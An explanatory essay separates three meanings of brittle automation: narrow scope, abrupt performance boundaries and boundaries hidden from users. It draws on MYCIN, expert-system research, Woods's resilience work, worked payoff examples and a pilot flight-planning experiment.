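# Narrow scope, abrupt boundaries and hidden boundaries: three meanings of brittle automation, and what broad pretraining does to each

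## What do people mean when they call automation brittle?

A brittle material snaps where another would bend. By the early 1980s computer scientists had borrowed the word for programs that did expert work inside a specialty and failed badly outside it, and people have since applied it to speech recognition, driverless cars, spacecraft and electricity supply. They use it for three different faults. Some mean that a system copes with few situations, others that its performance collapses when conditions go slightly beyond what it can handle, and others that its users cannot see where that limit lies. These faults often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all. But a system can have any one of them without the others, and a repair for one may do nothing for the rest.

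### A cholera patient

All three meanings appear in one example from the computer scientist John McCarthy. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) discusses MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked the physician for the patient's name, sex and age, the suspected bacteria and sites of infection, symptoms such as fever, and laboratory results. The physician typed single words or standard phrases in reply, and at the end the program printed a course of antibiotics. It ran the whole consultation by applying rules, each of which specified an action to take when a pattern matched the facts on file. On the cases its designers had in mind, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

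When a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the two weeks were up because nobody had treated the diarrhoea. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but nothing in them represented illness or death, so they could not account for a patient who might die before the drug worked.

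The program's scope was narrow, since its rules covered a small area that did not include intestinal infections. The boundary of that area also looks abrupt, because a few different words in answer to the program's questions separated specialist-level advice from advice that would let the patient die. This is a reading of McCarthy's example, and his one case beyond the boundary cannot show how steep the drop was in general. The boundary was also hidden, because the tetracycline recommendation had the same form as a sound recommendation for meningitis.

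McCarthy also described a case where MYCIN's boundary was visible. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a bacterium that was not on the program's list, it printed "unrecognized response". The message required only a list lookup, not any knowledge of the program's own limits, and it alerted the physician at once. The cholera bacterium was on the list, so the consultation went ahead.

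Whether the cholera boundary was hidden depended on the user. McCarthy thought a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. A user without medical training would not have known that anything was missing. McCarthy also asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some had no objection as long as somebody kept the database current with new tests, diseases and drugs, which is a worry about scope. Others thought the program was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits, a problem that updating the database would not have fixed.

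### Definitions

A system's *boundary* is where its chance of success falls below what the job requires. Jobs differ in what they require, so a program with the same error rate at both tasks can be inside its boundary when it suggests films and outside it when it suggests drug doses.

A system has *narrow scope* if it meets the required success rate in only a small share of the situations it may face. Scope also depends on where people use the system. MYCIN was much less narrow on a ward full of patients with blood infections than it would have been in a village clinic.

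A system has an *abrupt boundary* if its success falls from high to low over a small change in the situation. A *success curve* plots the chance of success against difficulty, task length or some other measure. Suppose a job requires success 95% of the time, and two systems both manage 97% up to difficulty level five. At level six one of them drops to 10%, while the other slips to 94%, then to 91% at level seven and 87% at level eight. The two have the same scope and the same boundary, but one level past it the first system usually fails, while the second does almost as well as before. Engineers call the second system's gradual decline as conditions worsen *graceful degradation*.

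A *hidden boundary* is one where users cannot tell, before they rely on an output, which side of it they are on. The timing matters because the resulting damage reveals nearly every boundary afterwards.

Everyday machines can have some of these properties without the others. A vending machine's coin slot accepts a few types of coin and rejects everything else, so its scope is narrow and its boundary is abrupt, but the boundary isn't hidden because the buyer gets the rejected coin back. A car's navigation system with old maps covers a whole country and gets worse only slowly as roads change, but its boundary is hidden because the screen doesn't show which streets are out of date.

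### Expert systems and the hope placed in breadth

McCarthy's definition of "brittle" included two of these ideas. He meant that programs like MYCIN are "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers", and that they usually fail to recognise their own limitations. These programs were called expert systems, and engineers built them by questioning specialists and writing if-then rules by hand. The early arguments about brittleness were mostly about expert systems.

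Their narrowness was closely tied to their success. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program performs a complex task well mainly because it has a great deal of specific knowledge about that task. Many useful jobs are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules bring a program up to the level of a typical practitioner, and about as many again take it much of the way to full expertise. Their showpiece was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one chemical formula, spatial geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Knowledge of how atoms bond cut these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph cut them to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry removed some 200,000 more, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then left only one.

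Such knowledge is of little use even slightly outside the specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. According to *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the project Lenat went on to lead, the rules in such a program are useless outside their domain, and engineers cannot reuse them even for similar problems.

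In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed the Cyc project as a cure for brittleness, which they took to be what happens when software meets problems its builders did not foresee. They planned to build a very large store of general knowledge over the coming decade, modeled on how people cope with surprise. They argued that as a person's expert knowledge runs out, the person draws on more and more general knowledge, reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Some of it is encyclopedia facts, and some is what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. The rest is specialist knowledge from distant fields, which people use by analogy. For example, a doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy force and ask how to contain it.

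Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea the Breadth Hypothesis. They described an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, where it falls "precipitously". People fall too, "but their plateau is much broader and their fall is more graceful". The width of the plateau is scope, and the steepness of the fall is abruptness. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought general knowledge would improve both, and they explained how it would make the fall more gradual. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can turn to general electronics, then to experience with the same manufacturer's other products, then to a comparison with leaking water pipes, and finally to switching the circuit off and on again. Each method is weaker than the one before it but works in some cases where that one fails.

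They wrote that they called this a hypothesis rather than a principle because they had less hard evidence for breadth than for specific knowledge. The hypothesis also concerns only what a system can do. It gives no reason to expect that a user could see the edge of the plateau, however wide the plateau became.

John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (search methods modelled on biological evolution), told Husbands in *An Interview with John Holland* that his field took off around 1990 partly because the expert systems of the day were so plainly brittle and his group's work "offered a way around that". He thought AI researchers had neglected learning and relied too much on the idea that they could put in all the expertise by hand.

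Holland's alternative, the learning classifier system, also consisted of if-then rules, but it generated them itself by trial and error, as Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain in *Adaptive Computation*. Rules that fitted the current situation competed to act. Rules whose predictions led to rewards grew stronger and passed some of the gain back to earlier rules that had set up the success, while a genetic algorithm recombined existing rules into new ones. Holland hoped that broad default rules would come to cover ordinary cases and narrower rules the exceptions, with untested rules in reserve for situations that no strong rule fitted. He called this competition "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty", a claim about how a system fails as much as about how much it covers. This was more an aim than a result. Booker, in *A New Approach to Encoding Actions in Classifier Systems*, likewise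 describes the framework as "designed to exhibit non-brittle behavior", and Forrest and Mitchell report that other learning methods are now more popular for practical control problems.

### One word, two faults

By the time machine learning had displaced hand-written rules, "brittle" had gained a second, related sense while keeping its old one. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot who works on the safety of automated vehicles, uses both. In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, she writes that brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions "outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her example is speech software that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. This is narrow scope, because the system does not serve a whole population of speakers.

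She later applies the word to vision software that stops recognising an object because of "some small perturbation", such as snow covering part of a lane marking or a branch hanging across a traffic sign. In one experiment she cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit. Stop signs are central to a driving system's scope, so the stickers exposed an abrupt boundary well inside that scope. Cummings reports that engineers commonly respond to brittleness by collecting more examples, and she doubts how far that can go. Her doubt is most persuasive for the stickers, because nobody can photograph every small alteration to a sign, whereas more recordings from Appalachia would plausibly help with Appalachian speakers.

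### Collapse at the boundary

David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how organisations and automated systems cope with surprise, uses "brittle" to refer only to abruptness. His *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, written for a 2016 guide from the International Risk Governance Center, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundary. Woods deliberately compares such systems to materials under stress.

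Woods's definition differs from the expert-system tradition in that it doesn't treat having a boundary as a defect. He argues that every system has one, because resources are finite and conditions keep changing. Brittleness, in his sense, depends on how the system behaves as it crosses that boundary. A system with enormous scope can therefore still be brittle, and widening its scope moves the point where problems start without necessarily making them milder.

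For Woods, the opposite of brittleness is *graceful extensibility*, a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundary. His standard example is the hospital emergency room. When patients pour in after a disaster, the staff change how they work, bring in other resources and reorder their priorities, so they can keep functioning in circumstances their routine could not have handled. Graceful extensibility is a stronger property than graceful degradation. A torch that dims slowly as its battery drains degrades gracefully, but it cannot get more power. MYCIN could not adapt like the emergency room staff either, because it had only one way of working.

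Woods proposes tracking the danger by measuring *saturation*, meaning how much of its capacity to respond a system is already using to meet current demands. A system near saturation has little capacity left for the next event, and it collapses if disturbances keep coming faster than it can respond. Its results may look normal until then, which is one way an abrupt boundary can also be hidden.

### Boundaries that people misjudge

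Woods distinguishes how crisp a system's boundary is from how well people understand it, writing that a boundary can be "crisp or blurred, static or dynamic, well-modeled or misunderstood". All the combinations are possible. A crisp boundary that everybody understands, like the height limit of a tunnel, causes little harm. Boundaries can also move, which makes old knowledge about them out of date. MYCIN's boundary moved when researchers identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease, although nobody had changed the program.

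He is pessimistic about which combination is usual. Stakeholders easily become overconfident about where the boundary lies, and systems "are more brittle than stakeholders realize". His explanation is that operators, nurses and engineers anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, so the system fails less often than its design would suggest, and others take the good record as a sign of a good design. If McCarthy's physician had compensated in this way by adding treatment for the diarrhoea on his own initiative, the file would have shown a MYCIN prescription and a recovered patient.

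In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy and Addresses the Brittleness Problem*, the abstract of a lecture to control engineers, Woods calls this a repeated empirical finding and cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a collapse of the Texas energy system. These cases drew attention because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how common the pattern is, but they do show that it affects well-funded organisations with expert staff. Pilot and laboratory studies, discussed later, give firmer evidence on what users notice. Woods also complains that since 1987, whenever he raises the problem, people have told him that the next advance in AI, algorithms or control theory will escape it.

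### Broad pretraining

The current candidate for that advance is broad pretraining, which means training one model on a very large and varied body of data before adapting it to particular uses. For a language model, the data are mostly text, including web pages, books and computer code, and the model is trained to predict the next fragment from what comes before it. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but they don't write rules for blood infections or any other subject.

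The result is a general-purpose model, a broadly pretrained model that accepts almost any request in ordinary language. A person can ask the same model about cholera, a tax form and a faulty circuit. In effect, this pursues Lenat's goal of a wide base of general knowledge under every specialty, but by a method closer to Holland's, since the model learns that knowledge.

The Breadth Hypothesis would predict that a broadly pretrained model works well over a wider range and fails more gradually outside it. Woods would expect a boundary to remain somewhere, and people to be overconfident about where it is. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post and not an authoritative source, usefully warns against confusing generalisation, which is the handling of things poorly represented in the training data, with the ability to do many different things. A model might answer a thousand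 kinds of question because its training data covered all of them, and still fail badly on the next kind. Its success on the thousand is good evidence about scope, but showing how steeply performance drops beyond them, and whether the person reading the answer could have seen the drop coming, requires separate evidence.

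## How can the three be told apart and measured?

Two curves are enough to define all three properties. The success curve p(x) gives a system's chance of success in each situation x, and q(x) gives the user's estimate of that chance. Scope and abruptness describe the success curve, and hiddenness describes the gap between the two curves. A developer can change scope and abruptness in the laboratory, but hiddenness also depends on what users have seen and what they assume.

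Even estimating p(x) requires repeated runs, because a single run gives only a success or a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which work through tasks over many steps using tools such as web browsers, and ran every task five times. Five runs are few enough that a system with an 80% chance of success on a task will pass all of them about a third of the time.

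Researchers can pool many tasks of similar difficulty to get a steadier success rate, but pooling hides how the failures are spread across tasks. An average of 80% could mean that each task succeeds in four runs out of five, or that four tasks out of five always succeed and the fifth never does. Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score that separates these cases. They double each task's success rate, subtract one, square the result and average over tasks, which gives 0.36 in the first case and 1 in the second. Tasks that always fail may share a feature that a user could learn to spot, but there may be no such feature when every task fails occasionally.

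### Scope

Scope is the share of situations in which p(x) is at least as high as the job requires, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs where the system is used.

The required rate depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses 4, and handing the case back to a person scores 0. A system that is right with probability p then scores p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits Chow (1970) with the optimal rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold t in the instructions of language model tests, so that the model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. At t = 80% the penalty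 is 4 points, as in the example above.

The value of handing a case back depends on who receives it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the threshold for a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem with some effort. If the person is always right and the effort subtracts 1 from the value of the result, handing back is worth 0 and the threshold is 80%. If the effort subtracts only 0.5, the threshold rises to 90%. The same system therefore has a smaller scope when the person receiving its cases can solve them with less effort.

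Scope is easy to confuse with coverage, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines as the fraction of cases a system answers. A system that answers everything has 100% coverage even if its scope is narrow. The paper pairs coverage with risk, the average error on the cases the system answers. Measuring both is useful because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer cases.

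### Abruptness

Abruptness is how fast p(x) falls once it passes the required rate. The simplest measure is the drop from the last level inside the boundary to the first one outside. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh), an early attempt to formalise the idea for communications networks, instead divides performance within the specified operating conditions by performance outside them. It calls these two quantities hardness and ductility, terms borrowed from materials science. A ratio of averages is steadier than a single drop, but it doesn't show whether performance outside the boundary fell gradually or all at once.

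Both measures depend on what is on the horizontal axis. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and volume of material. They then plotted the success of 15 language models against each scale. Later models have long overtaken the most accurate of these, OpenAI's o1, but the point about measurement still holds. Success fell steeply as questions demanded more attention and scanning, and much more gently as they demanded more knowledge of the social sciences, so the same models on the same questions seemed to have an abrupt boundary on one scale and a gradual one on another. Zhou and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped function that can only fall as demands rise, so the curves are smoother than the data and would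 not show a pocket of failures among the easy questions.

Their volume scale also helps avoid confusing a question's length with the difficulty of its steps. A question that counts as right only if ten simple additions are all right is harder than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no harder. A system that gets each sum right 98% of the time gets all ten right about 82% of the time, if its errors are independent. Its success rate is flat when plotted against the difficulty of the sums but declines steadily when plotted against the length of the question. The same choice of axis arises with time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

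No single scale is the correct one. The most useful is probably one that users can see and along which conditions drift in practice, since an abrupt drop in performance on a scale nobody can observe looks to the user like random failure. People's judgments of difficulty may not match the system's failures at all. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this kind of unevenness.

### Hiddenness

Hiddenness is the gap between p(x) and q(x), so measuring it requires finding out what users believe. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) models those beliefs coarsely, as a function that marks each input true or false according to whether the user trusts the AI to get it right. Comparing those marks with the cases the system can handle gives the share of cases the user misjudges. The paper is mainly about updates. A new version may be better on average but fail on something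 the old version got right. The user's marks are then out of date, and a boundary that was visible becomes hidden.

Finer measures estimate how likely people think an AI is to succeed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) models people's beliefs about an AI's ability using item response theory, the statistical method exam designers use to place people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) inferred beliefs from bids. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward whenever it succeeded. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should bid 25 cents if they think success is 50% likely.

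The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, which on that reading correspond to estimates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The estimates may be low partly because participants were cautious about losing money. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill. Even so, the tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the best and worst groups, while the implied estimates fell by only 12.

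A user's mistaken belief about a system's accuracy doesn't always matter. If a job requires 80% accuracy, a user who thinks the system is right 85% of the time will use it. That is the right decision if the true figure is 98%, but the user will lose a great deal if it is 5%. Measuring how hidden a boundary is by the payoff lost accounts for this difference and puts all three properties in the same units.

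### Three systems under one payoff rule

Suppose there are ten equally common levels of difficulty, with the payoffs above: 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for a case handed back. The cliff system is excellent up to level 7 and nearly useless after that. The slope system's success rate falls by 6.2 percentage points with each level. The narrow system answers only the three easiest levels and hands back the rest.

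| | Cliff system | Slope system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% on levels 1–7, 5% on levels 8–10 | falls evenly from 98% on level 1 to 42.2% on level 10 | 98% on levels 1–3, hands back levels 4–10 |
| Average success over all ten levels | 70.1% | 70.1% | does not apply |
| Scope, if the job requires 80% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Drop in success at the boundary | 93 points | 6.2 points | does not apply |
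| Payoff per case when users send it everything | −0.495 | −0.495 | 0.27 |
| Payoff per case when users send it only what pays | 0.63 | 0.177 | 0.27 |

The first two systems get the same share of cases right, so a benchmark of average accuracy would score them equally. If users send them everything, both lose the same amount, because wrong answers cost more than right ones bring in. They differ only once users know where the boundary is. Users of the cliff system can then use it for the seven levels it handles well and hand back the other three. Users of the slope system have to stop after level 3, since success at level 4 is 79.4%, just under the requirement. The slope system gets many more hard cases right than the cliff system, but not reliably enough for anybody to use it on those cases.

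An abrupt boundary in a known place can therefore be more useful than a gradual decline, and people can also work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted failures in AIs that commanded units in a battle game. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the rule could keep the AI working by moving their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant.

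The cliff system quickly loses its advantage if users misjudge where the cliff is. If they go one level too far, its payoff per case falls from 0.63 to 0.255, while the slope system's falls only from 0.177 to 0.174. If they go two levels too far, the cliff system's payoff is −0.12 and the slope system's is 0.14.

Users are also less likely to see the cliff coming. With 20 cases at each level, the slope system would produce on average 0.4 errors on level 1, 1.6 on level 2 and 2.9 on level 3. These errors give some warning before the boundary, provided that somebody checks the answers and cases arrive roughly in order of difficulty. The cliff system would produce 0.4 errors per 20 cases at every level up to 7 and then 19 at level 8. Early errors are useful, and according to Woods, some operators of critical digital infrastructure deliberately "embrace" small failures and study them afterwards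 without assigning blame. A slope's boundary is harder to locate, since telling 85.6% success from 79.4% with reasonable confidence takes about 300 cases at each of the two levels, but a user who misplaces it by one level loses almost nothing.

The narrow system is the least capable of the three, yet it earns more than the slope system even when users know exactly where the slope's boundary lies, and far more than either broad system when they don't. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* similarly suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may give a better team result than a more capable and complicated one. In the table, the narrow system's advantage depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were 1 instead of 4, sending everything to either broad system would earn 0.402 per case and the narrow system only 0.288. They would earn the same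 at a penalty of about 1.4. The broad system with the hidden boundary is therefore a better choice than the narrow one for film suggestions but a much worse one for drug doses.

The tie between the cliff and slope systems depends on the mix of cases. If levels 8 to 10 made up 60% of the work instead of 30%, the cliff system would average 42.2% success and the slope system 60.8%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of AI agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

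### Two ways to lose from a hidden boundary

People can misjudge a system in other ways than by sending it everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. It splits the users' loss relative to that ideal into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

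In the cliff example, someone who uses the system on every case relies on it too often (100% of the time instead of 70%), and the whole loss of 1.125 per case is reliance loss. Another user might rely on the system for exactly 70% of cases but choose them at random. That rate is correct, but the payoff is −0.347, a loss of 0.977 that is all discrimination loss. A survey of how much people trust the system would not detect the second user's problem.

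Guo and colleagues objected to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can follow that rule without knowing beforehand whether the advice is right. Under this definition, a user who accepts a 98% reliable answer that happens to be wrong has over-relied, even though accepting it was the best decision available. Measuring in payoffs also separates serious misjudgments from minor ones. Mistakenly using the slope system on level 4 lowers the payoff by only 0.03 each time, compared with 3.75 for using the cliff system on level 8.

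Bansal and colleagues argued that a slightly less accurate AI may make a better partner, because if people accept its recommendations only when it is confident, its accuracy on the cases they would solve themselves is wasted. They tested this by training models to maximise the team's payoff. On a dataset for predicting hospital deaths, their linear model was 0.4 points less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, but its expected team payoff was higher, at 0.760 against 0.694. However, they calculated the expected payoff from the model's own stated probabilities. When they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.765, and the same thing happened on most of their other datasets. The argument is logically sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

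### Do the properties really vary separately?

Engineers already treat a material's strength and ductility as independent properties. Klishin, Kirkley and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Robust Design in Systems Physics* and apply both properties to ship layouts. They measured how strong outside demands had to be before a layout gave way to a different one, and how far it could shift before that happened. Some layouts were strong but not ductile. This is only an analogy for automation, where the case for independence depends on finding systems that differ in one property and match in the other two.

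A lift has a much wider scope than the vending machine's coin slot, because it serves nearly every group of people who step into it. Its boundary is just as abrupt and visible, since an overloaded lift sounds an alarm and does not move.

Reading glasses are as narrow in scope as the coin slot, and the wearer can see their limits just as easily. They fail less abruptly, because print blurs gradually as it moves away from the one distance they suit.

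The lift and a video call both work over a wide range and then fail suddenly, but they differ in how hidden the boundary is. Bush and colleagues give multimedia over a network as an example of performance that degrades rapidly once bandwidth drops past a certain point. The lift's passengers hear an alarm before they move, while the caller usually cannot see how much bandwidth is left. The car with old maps, described earlier, shows that a gradual boundary can also be hidden.

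A boundary can also be strange without being hidden. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well a tool's limits match what people expect beforehand and how clearly people perceive those limits. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it has superhuman arithmetic and no language, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does.

The three are independent in the sense that any combination is possible, but some combinations are more common than others. An abrupt boundary tends to stay hidden because it produces few early errors, and a gradual one makes scope sensitive to the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 instead of 4, the job would require only 50% success, and the slope system's scope would jump from 30% to 80%, while the cliff system's would stay at 70%.

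### Matching the repair to the fault

Narrow scope needs more coverage, such as more rules, more training data or more kinds of case. An abrupt boundary needs a fallback, either a weaker method or a person who takes over when the main method fails. A hidden boundary needs a signal, such as a warning, a stated confidence level or a refusal to answer.

| Repair to the cliff system | Payoff if users know the boundary | Payoff if users send everything not flagged |
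|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | −0.495 |
| Coverage: 98% success on level 8 as well | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Fallback: 70% success on levels 8–10 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Signalling: a warning on 80% of cases at levels 8–10, and on 10% of the others by mistake | 0.63 | 0.342 |

Extra coverage is the only repair that helps users who already know the boundary. For users who don't, it reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, which is the risk in answering every complaint of brittleness with more data. The fallback doesn't help users who know the boundary, because 70% is still below the requirement and they do better to hand those cases back. For everyone else, it turns a serious loss into a gain.

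The warning works despite being wrong fairly often. At that rate of false alarms, users who send the system every unflagged case would break even only if the warning caught about half of the cases past the boundary. But no warning can raise the payoff above 0.63, because it doesn't make the system more capable.

Repairs can also work against each other. Bush and colleagues discuss a proposal to soften the failure of network applications by keeping some bandwidth in reserve. With a larger reserve, the network drops fewer calls but can serve fewer users. Similarly, a system that switches to a fallback without alerting anyone may make the drop in performance less abrupt but leave the boundary hidden.

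To be useful as a signal, confidence must differ from case to case. Suppose the cliff system gave 70.1% confidence with every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 70.1% of the time, but users applying the 80% rule would hand back everything and earn nothing, although seven levels out of ten were safe to use. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score *discrimination* separately from calibration. They take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. The constant 70.1% would get no credit on this measure, while a system that gave 90% on levels 1 to 7 and 60% on levels 8 to 10 would do well. That system would be poorly calibrated, since it would give 60% where the true rate is 5%, but users who followed the 80% rule would earn the full 0.63.

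## What did older automation show about each kind of boundary?

Researchers ran controlled experiments on some of the automation built before general-purpose models, and accident investigators examined some of its failures almost second by second. Both kinds of evidence help show which property caused the damage in a given case, and whether a remedy changed that property or a different one.

### Narrow scope, indoors and out

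Narrow scope does little harm when engineers can limit a system's surroundings to what it was designed to handle. In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth (2014) attribute the success of driverless trains, household robots and process control to environments that people had described, controlled and anticipated well. An airport train, for example, has its own track, so its designers decide most of what it will encounter.

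When a storm builds across an airliner's path, the crew must choose a new route, weighing safety against fuel, time and passenger comfort. A computer can search the possible routes much faster than a pilot can, but only with the weather model its designers gave it. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) built a route planner with a simplified model and studied how 30 pilots from eight major airlines used it. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially.

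The planner overlaid current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map of the United States, and calculated fuel and arrival time for up to four routes at once. Layton and colleagues made three versions and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. In the *sketching version*, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in details such as altitudes and fuel. The *constraints version* added a search tool that found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The *automatic version* had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It chose that route using limits of no turbulence and no rain.

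The planner's model was incomplete because it treated forecasts as certain. It counted a route that just missed a forecast storm as clear, even if the storm might easily move into its path. This flaw was present in all four cases the pilots worked through, but it produced a poor suggestion only in Case 3, which the researchers had included for that purpose.

### The poor plan

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, with some tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. A western route was more reasonable, although it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end.

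The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who ended up with the route the computer favoured or one much like it.

| | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching version | Constraints version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Portland to the Chicago area | reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2, Oakland to Joliet | best on fuel and time | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3, Cheyenne to San Antonio | poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
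| Case 4, Albuquerque to New Orleans | slightly quicker, slightly riskier | 5 | 5 | 7 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, summarises its main result as one design leading four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. Case 1 gives much firmer evidence that the design affected the choice of route. Nine pilots in ten took the computer's route when they had a search tool, while two in ten arrived at it by sketching, a difference that Layton and colleagues found significant at the 0.004 level. However, every route the pilots chose in that case was acceptable.

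The automatic group's column also shows that the boundary was only partly hidden. These pilots took the suggested route, or something close to it, nine and ten times out of ten in the two cases where it was good, and four times out of ten when it was poor, so most of them noticed something wrong. Giving everyone the cases in the same order probably made the problem harder to notice. By Case 3 the automatic group had seen two good suggestions, and people tend to monitor automation less closely once it has proved reliable.

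A single poor plan can't easily show whether the boundary was also abrupt, but one detail suggests that it was. When pilots asked for no turbulence and no rain in Case 3, the search tool returned the eastern route. When they allowed light turbulence and light rain, it returned a western one. Relaxing the request slightly changed the plan from dangerous to sensible. Because the planner treated the forecast as fact, it could meet the stricter request by routing the flight through a gap in the weather that might not stay open.

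### Why checking didn't help more

The evidence in Case 3 is against the explanation that the automatic group trusted the computer and stopped thinking. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group.

Several of them then made the same mistake. They looked at the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one only because they found turbulence in the last third of the flight. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the computer's route and showed no sign of having considered that the storms beside it might move. One pilot who did this said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

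Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label because it gives a designer nothing to change. Their explanation starts with what each version of the system led pilots to look at. In Case 1, all three groups had access to the same weather data. Pilots who sketched a route had to build it one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to stay north of the storm or turn towards their destination, so they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a route further north. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a search tool looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine.

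The researchers had built the planner and knew about its flaw. Before the experiment, they had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast uncertainty. But they hadn't realised that this would matter in Case 1, where the flaw would show. They wrote that they had unintentionally mimicked the pilots who used the automatic version.

The harm in Case 3 came from narrow scope combined with a partly hidden boundary. Narrow scope produced the bad plan, and four pilots accepted it because they misjudged it. The sketching version used the same weather model but made no suggestion, which changed what the pilots examined and so how likely they were to see where the model failed.

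### The price of withholding suggestions

Withholding suggestions also led some pilots to choose worse routes. In Case 2, a storm blocked the way and pilots could go north or south of it. The southern gap looked easier but had headwinds, while the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, three of them without opening the wind map, and their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Every pilot in the automatic group went north. In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew around the eastern side of the whole storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

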